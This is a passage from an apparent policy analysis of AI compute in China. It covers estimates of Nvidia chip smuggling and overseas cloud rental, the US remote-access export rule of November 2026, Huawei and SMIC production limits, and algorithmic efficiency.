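Smuggling has two stages, diversion and resale. A company outside China buys servers as if for its own use, then sends them to China, where brokers resell them. The resale market is fairly open because selling the chips there breaks no Chinese law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that in 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. ChinaTalk points out that they also can't expect Nvidia to repair a large cluster.

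Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone, and the front company couldn't have stored or used most of what it ordered.

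The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equal to only about 86,000. It is unclear whether the remaining 50,000 went to China. When Epoch AI published its list in April 2026, prosecutors had not yet proved most of the allegations in court.

### Estimating an undeclared trade

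Epoch AI built two models of the same quantity, one for each stage of smuggling. The diversion model starts with the alleged cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowers this figure because some reports are probably false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

A simplified version of the estimate shows how much it depends on the assumed detection rate. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, then adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20% for unreliable reports leaves about 150,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all diversion, the true total is four times as large, or about 610,000. It would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

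Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could produce almost all of that range. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI chose a median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which have detection rates of about 25% and 33%. It reasons that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

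The method is also sensitive to single cases. Without the Supermicro case, the simplified estimate would fall from about 610,000 to about 270,000, even though the amount of smuggling would be the same. Large schemes may also be easier to detect than small ones. If so, multiplying the large cases by four overstates how much smuggling remains undetected.

The resale model multiplies the number of brokers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 brokers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added chips that users import without a broker, which it guessed were about a fifth of the total. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end is very high because errors in the number of brokers and in sales per broker multiply.

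Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median estimate is 660,000 through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. At the upper end of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than half.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
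| Epoch AI, diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than either model's range because averaging lets errors cancel out. But both models use some of the same press reports, so one mistake could affect both, and the real uncertainty is probably wider.

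The three organisations' estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent, which makes the overlap weaker evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS too. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Supermicro case came out, which suggests that another large case could change all three estimates.

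### What trade records can prove

Customs records provide a partly independent check. A smuggler may hide a shipment's destination from the exporting country but has less reason to hide its arrival from China, where the trade is legal. Smuggling would explain the gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of servers sent from Malaysia to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a much larger gap for Taiwan. The value of servers China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending to China.

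Much of this mismatch could come from legal trade. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a Malaysian company, which resells it to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import from Taiwan. The records would disagree even if the server contained only ordinary processors and everyone had obeyed the law.

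The servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. From this, Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of them contain AI chips, and they estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years combined.

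But some of that money must have gone on ordinary servers, and no one can tell from a price whether a chip had a licence. The US government approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for China in 2026, and some may appear in the same statistics. Trade records can show that expensive servers reached China indirectly, but an investigator needs shipping papers or witnesses to show that a particular sale was illegal.

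C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, searched for documents of this kind and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. This is strong evidence that smuggling happens, but the documented sales total only about $15 million, which C4ADS thinks is almost certainly a small part of the trade.

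SemiAnalysis's highest estimate is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. To convert this to H100-equivalents, we can use Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), which estimates that a large Malaysian site running H100s and B300s has 584,000 H100-equivalents on 473 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025.

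The SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year, so both could be right. But it draws on private data, and the firm infers large-scale smuggling partly from a gap between the number of chips that leave the factories and the smaller number that turn up in data centres outside China. That gap would also include chips sitting in warehouses waiting for a power connection.

Customers billed in Singapore provide about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report on the risks of using Southeast Asian compute. Nvidia denies that this is evidence of diversion. It says that a billing address isn't a delivery address and that large cloud companies send almost all of these chips to data centres elsewhere in the region. That is a good reason not to infer smuggling from Nvidia's accounts, but it doesn't explain the customs mismatches, which concern where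 the servers went.

### Why renting was mostly legal

American export rules were written to control goods moving across borders. When a company in Beijing sent a training job to a data centre in Malaysia, the chips stayed in Malaysia, so the rules generally required no licence. Wallstreetcn lists three exceptions: customers on an American blacklist, customers that hid their ownership from the cloud company, and chips that were moved to China.

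Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security already had the power to attach conditions about remote customers to chip export licences, but hadn't used it, probably because officials saw no immediate threat to national security. The Decoder reports that Nvidia told The Wall Street Journal the rules allowed such clouds outside China "by design".

Renting grew after April 2025, when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20. According to TechSpot, Chinese developers leased capacity from foreign operators whose chips were better than those the developers could legally buy. ByteDance had already been renting H100s in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud since February 2025. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes plans for a much larger cluster there, equal to about 90,000 H100s. Tencent made a $1.2 billion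 deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. Many customers signed contracts for five to seven years.

Chinese companies commonly trained models abroad and ran them on weaker chips at home. Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. But that delay matters little if all the chips training a model are in one building and only the instructions, the data and the finished weights cross the border.

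### How much compute China rented

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated an upper and a lower bound on that amount. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American laboratories use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million.

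That upper bound includes all the computing power Chinese customers could conceivably have rented, although other customers were using most of it. King's lower bound, 670,000, comes from deals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it. ChinaTalk simulated the size of the known projects, added an allowance for unknown ones, and got a median of about 1 million and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

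The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that remote access had supplied as much as a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power. King's lower figure of 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad fits this well. China had about 2 million at home at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so those abroad would be a quarter of the total. ChinaTalk's median would make the share about a third.

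The largest unknown is how much computing power Chinese companies rent from the big American cloud providers. ChinaTalk asked all four major providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none disclosed it. Chinese companies probably rent some inside the United States, but according to the Carnegie study they are likely to prefer other countries, where Washington is less able to gather intelligence on them. That ability to monitor a hub's users is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described, and customers can avoid it by choosing a different hub.

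Rented and smuggled chips add similar amounts to China's compute, but the US government can still cut off the rented ones.

### The rule of November 2026

The US government began closing this route in stages. In May 2026 it said it would require licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance didn't make data centres stop using the chips they already had. In July a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August the Bureau was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips.

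The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies everywhere outside the United States. If a data centre buys chips for other customers and later switches them to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence for the switch.

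"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also accounts for arithmetic precision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would be more than 100 times the threshold.

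Another part of the rule targets smuggling. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to American-headquartered companies are exempt if the seller reports them. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, a route that Huawei once used to get chips from TSMC through an intermediary.

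Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster says some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals can be contested, so past deals may end up in dispute.

### The first effects

Before the rule came out, Nvidia was already setting its cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota, and the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). Chinese companies were already rushing to rent capacity abroad because they feared the scandal around Jensen Huang would bring new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

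A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Nanos and colleagues add that banks had suspended loans for related projects and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Suppliers and lenders were therefore cutting off the trade months before the licensing deadline.

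On 1 December the Financial Times reported that Nscale, a British cloud company, still had about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). The leases included 6,000 Nvidia GB300s in Indonesia for Tencent. These chips are far above the threshold, so the Tencent deal could be an early test of how the Bureau uses its new power.

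If American companies take over the chips that Chinese customers give up, the rule widens the gap by increasing American computing power as well as reducing China's. In the earlier worked example, Chinese developers rented 0.5 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead was 7 to 1 when chips were counted by who uses them. Moving those rented chips to American users would raise the lead to about 9.4 to 1.

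### How far enforcement can reach

Under the rule, Chinese companies can still legally rent amounts below the threshold, or use data centres inside the United States, since no chip is exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. A company like ByteDance needs a great deal of compute for this, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a language model.

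The government will review licence applications case by case, so it can also choose to let rentals continue. That gives Washington something to trade in negotiations with Beijing, as it did with the H20.

Even so, enforcement could probably stop most large rentals. A cluster big enough to train a leading model needs hundreds of megawatts of power, or nearly that, as well as a known landlord and usually a bank loan. Its owner also expects to buy new chips every year or two, so losing future supplies is a serious threat. The threat is weaker for an owner that already has all the chips it needs for a seven-year contract. Small rentals through companies that conceal their Chinese ownership will be much harder to find.

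Smuggling is harder to stop. The new licence requirement should reduce the number of chips available for diversion in the five listed countries, but the Bureau published no country-by-country evidence for its choice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The list omits Vietnam and India, through which C4ADS traced shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the staff who have to enforce it. A specialist quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) had never seen that happen with a Bureau rule.

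Inspections help only if they continue after the chips are installed. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect it on site, yet Epoch AI lists those chips as diverted. Repeated checks on the largest buyers would be more useful, since two companies account for most of the alleged diversions. The regular location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act might have revealed the gap in Megaspeed's inventory much earlier.

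Blocking rentals could also make smuggling more profitable. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Malaysia will pay more for chips at home, and a higher price attracts more smugglers. But at twice the normal price, $1 billion buys half as many chips, so controls can slow a buyer down even when they don't stop smuggling.

The chips that smugglers have already brought into China will matter less as the world's stock grows. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about 3% of that stock at the end of 2025. If the stock keeps growing at its recent rate, the same chips will make up about 1% at the end of 2026.

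## China's own chip production

Foreign governments cannot use export licences to block chips that China makes itself. If Chinese companies could match Nvidia's output, the American lead in compute would end even if export controls stopped smuggling. Huawei is the best indicator of how close they are, since it accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces.

Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. The average Ascend has about 0.6 times the peak speed of an H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 times. Multiplying the number of chips by their average speed gives 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output of compute is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

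A year of Huawei's output would add more than 40% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

### Printing fine patterns with older machines

SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy EUV machines. Its best tools are immersion machines, a kind of deep-ultraviolet machine that holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The closest spacing of lines that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

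p = 2k₁λ/NA

The closest spacing at which a lithography machine can print lines in one exposure is 2k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has an NA of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.27, it can print a line every 77 nanometres. The finest wires in a "7-nanometre" chip (the name refers to a generation of chips, not to a length) repeat about every 40 nanometres, which is too close for an immersion machine to print in one exposure. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure.

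SMIC can get around the limit by exposing the wafer repeatedly. It prints every second line, etches those lines into the material below, coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by half a spacing and prints the missing lines. Another method is to print a line, deposit a thin film on both sides of it and then dissolve the line, which leaves two walls in its place, or four if the process is repeated.

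The extra steps take machine time and ruin more chips. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and each needs four passes through the machine instead of one, so the machine finishes a quarter as many wafers. If each pass ruins 1% of the chips, 67% survive 40 passes, compared with 90% for ten passes. Together, the slower output and the extra losses leave the plant with less than a fifth as many working chips. Each pass also has to line up with the one before it to within a few nanometres.

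A government can pay for this inefficiency. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML could still sell China an older immersion machine, the NXT:1980, which can make 7-nanometre chips and probably finer ones if cost doesn't matter. But each further reduction in feature size needs more exposures. SMIC's newest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and TSMC's chips to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

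### Yield and the size of a chip

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects occur at random with density D, a chip of area A has none with probability e^(−DA), so yield falls quickly as chips get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70% of these chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips made on the same production line would work.

Manufacturing defects probably explain why Huawei's 2026 chip is slower than its 2025 chip. The 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each and three-quarters of the H100's peak speed. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and half the H100's peak speed. At the phone chip's defect density, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer also holds about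 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get more than twice as much compute from each wafer by making the slower chip.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire says the drop in speed may be a sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. This fits the yield explanation, because a foundry with fewer defects would have less reason to shrink the die.

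### Memory

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity for millions of Ascend dies a year, and thought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the bottleneck. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production supports their view. CXMT is China's largest memory maker, and XMC is a smaller one.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
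| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's HBM wafer starts, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that a chip is finished five months after its memory wafer enters production.

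On these assumptions, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM but gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. This is the basis for Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also had smuggled HBM equal to ten times the domestic supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

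The 1% estimate leaves out Huawei's 950PR chip. CXMT can probably supply its memory, so China could make it without foreign HBM. Including it would raise Huawei's share in 2026 from about half a percent to about 2%. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a user, when a model reads the prompt, because that stage takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. It is much less suited to writing the answer. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of this kind, but the company could change them if HBM stays scarce. Huawei's gap with Nvidia is also smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

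### Packaging, networks and software

Packaging is one of China's strengths because foreign chip companies have outsourced it to Chinese firms for decades. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. But a larger package contains more parts that can fail, and one failed part wastes the whole package.

Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports a 54% gain in density from partly stacking a 2026 phone chip. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, compared with only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend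 AI chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028 on a much denser process.

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. The Ascend 950 is half as fast as a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. This comparison assumes both companies keep roughly to their plans, but some of Nvidia's systems have already been delayed.

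Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the next one will link up to 8,192. Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed. In Huawei's larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so the benefit depends on how well software keeps related work on nearby chips.

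Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, though its rated speed is 76% of the H100's. Huawei could improve its software without any restricted machines, and the potential gains are large. Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs for running models differed almost fivefold in speed on the same Nvidia rack.

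### Three forecasts compared

In his median case, McGuire assumed that Huawei's production would more than double in 2026 and double again in 2027. In his high case, he doubled every figure. Patel and colleagues estimated production from memory supplies, as Epoch AI later did.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | About 2% |
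| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, no more foreign HBM | 805,000 | About 300,000 | Not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

All three put Huawei far behind Nvidia. Nvidia's output is so much larger that a forecast of Huawei's chip count could be off by a factor of two and still give Huawei a share in the low single digits.

The forecasts are less reliable about whether Huawei's production is growing. Patel and colleagues expected it to fall in 2026. They estimated that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI later put the number of chips with Chinese HBM at 240,000, which is close to that estimate. But Huawei seems to be making five times as many chips in total, because it still had foreign HBM and redesigned one product to use slower memory. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory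 and judged it unsuitable for leading language models. The estimate of 1% through 2028 could be wrong for the same reason if Huawei finds another substitute.

### The dies from Taiwan

American rules bar TSMC from making AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary. Patel and colleagues put the number at about 2.9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a lower figure of more than two million, which government officials gave to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Contrary Research, Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one in a Huawei processor, but denied wrongdoing. TSMC stopped the shipments and began an internal investigation.

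These dies could have supplied nearly all the Ascend chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips would need about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if packaging ruins a fifth of them. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so Huawei probably didn't rely on TSMC's alone, but its sales in those years are very weak evidence of what SMIC could produce.

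The stockpile of TSMC dies misled specialists. In autumn 2024 SemiAnalysis thought TSMC's contribution was small compared with SMIC's, but a year later its analysts wrote that Huawei's production would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Stockpiled memory had a similar effect. Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Much of the growth in Huawei's sales from 2024 to 2026 came from foreign parts that China can use only once, so it is weak evidence that the controls failed.

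Stockpiled machines let China add capacity after a ban. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that Chinese chipmakers bought years' worth of equipment ahead of expected restrictions, and that much of it still seemed to be uninstalled in 2024. Patel and colleagues add that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or not at all, which gave buyers time to place rush orders.

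### Imported machines and Chinese substitutes

Chinese plants still depend on foreign lithography. @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years in the field, estimates in *Lithography War* that about 350 advanced ASML machines operate in China. ASML supplies their parts and service. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, estimates that China produces five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At five a year, China would need 70 years to replace the 350 ASML machines.

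*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, for limited commercial use. A government roadmap from 2015 had called for them before 2025. Making a machine is also easier than making one that a chipmaker can run all day at high yield.

If the MATCH Act passes and Washington refuses to let ASML service its restricted machines in China, Chinese output should fall as parts wear out. @lithos_graphein argues that withdrawing service would backfire, because a Chinese toolmaker could take over the machines, dismantle them and collect operating data that ASML now keeps to itself. This is one person's judgement, and China is already taking ASML machines apart, but the operating data might be new to Chinese engineers and could help them improve their own designs. The Dutch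 government opposes the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" and objected to its reach outside American jurisdiction, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

China has built a prototype EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former ASML engineers work under false names. They finished the prototype in early 2025, using some parts from old ASML machines. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The main difficulty was matching the precision of Zeiss's optics. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

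In October 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Each exposure needs a certain amount of light energy, so a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one.

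Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. The experts' timeline could be consistent with the 2030 date in the Reuters report, which refers to working chips from a prototype. ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial production. China may need less time because it knows the method works and has ASML's machines to study, but a first chip in 2030 would still leave years of work on speed and reliability.

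### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics of the controls argue that they help China's chip industry by giving it customers. Chinese companies long preferred foreign chips and machines because they were better, despite government pressure to buy local ones. Once foreign supplies became unreliable, buying from Chinese suppliers looked prudent. Those suppliers could then use the income and their customers' complaints to improve their products. Epoch AI describes how this might work for Huawei's software, as Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips move their work to Huawei's Ascend chips and expose faults in the software.

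CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that export controls have spurred China to replace foreign chip technology with its own. It reports that Chinese suppliers had 10 to 15% of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The state had been spending heavily since 2014, about $150 billion in all, so money alone doesn't explain why the share rose when it did. The paper acknowledges that the gains probably came mostly from equipment for older kinds of chips. It also cites a forecast that Chinese designers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That is weaker evidence, because their share rises if Nvidia sells less, even if they make no more chips.

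In CSIS's earlier paper on equipment, Gregory Allen replies that China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and the 2015 roadmap included a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. Research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells, though the United States imposed no comparable controls on equipment there. Foreign suppliers trained Chinese customers and sold components to Chinese toolmakers until the 2022 rules stopped much of this help.

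Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own equipment, but distinguishes this from the ability to make it. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, fear of controls led it to assign more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology. This weakens the case for loosening the controls now, since a Chinese company would still have reason to fear their return. Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips also weaken that case.

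Studies of individual firms give the critics some support. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a 2007 American rule on products with military uses. They compared firms that imported the controlled products with firms that imported similar products narrowly excluded from the rule. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49% and their patenting by 41%. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, also found more patents and research among listed companies that the United States had blacklisted, though studies of the blacklist don't all agree. Neither result shows that the firms replaced what they had lost, or that China is close to building an EUV machine.

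Both sides may be right about different products. If the main obstacle is that customers won't buy a local product, controls remove that obstacle. This fits the equipment used to make older chips, which Chinese firms could already build reasonably well. If nobody in China can make the product, extra customers help much less, and losing foreign tools and advice hurts. Huawei's AI chips are currently closer to the second case, since Huawei is short of memory rather than buyers.

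Better evidence would separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of making the product. Chinese firms supply about 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film equipment but very little of the lithography equipment. Lithography has faced tight controls for longer, so the small domestic share counts against the critics, but lithography equipment is also harder to make. CXMT allows a closer comparison because it makes both HBM, which foreign firms can't freely sell to China, and ordinary memory, which they can. Its ordinary memory is a couple of years behind the leaders, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind. If the controls speed up substitution, CXMT should catch up faster in HBM than in ordinary memory, after allowing for the extra difficulty of stacking. If restrictions on tools matter more, HBM should stay further behind, even though Chinese buyers want all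 that CXMT can make.

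## Doing more with less compute

A Chinese developer that can't get more chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. Researchers measure the result as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 units of compute, and a year later a better method reaches the same performance with 25. Efficiency has risen fourfold, so if the developer uses all 100 units with the new method, it has 400 units of effective compute. The old method would have needed 400 units to produce an equally good model.

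Much of the gain in what is called algorithmic efficiency comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

### How fast efficiency improves

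The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. For image classification, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

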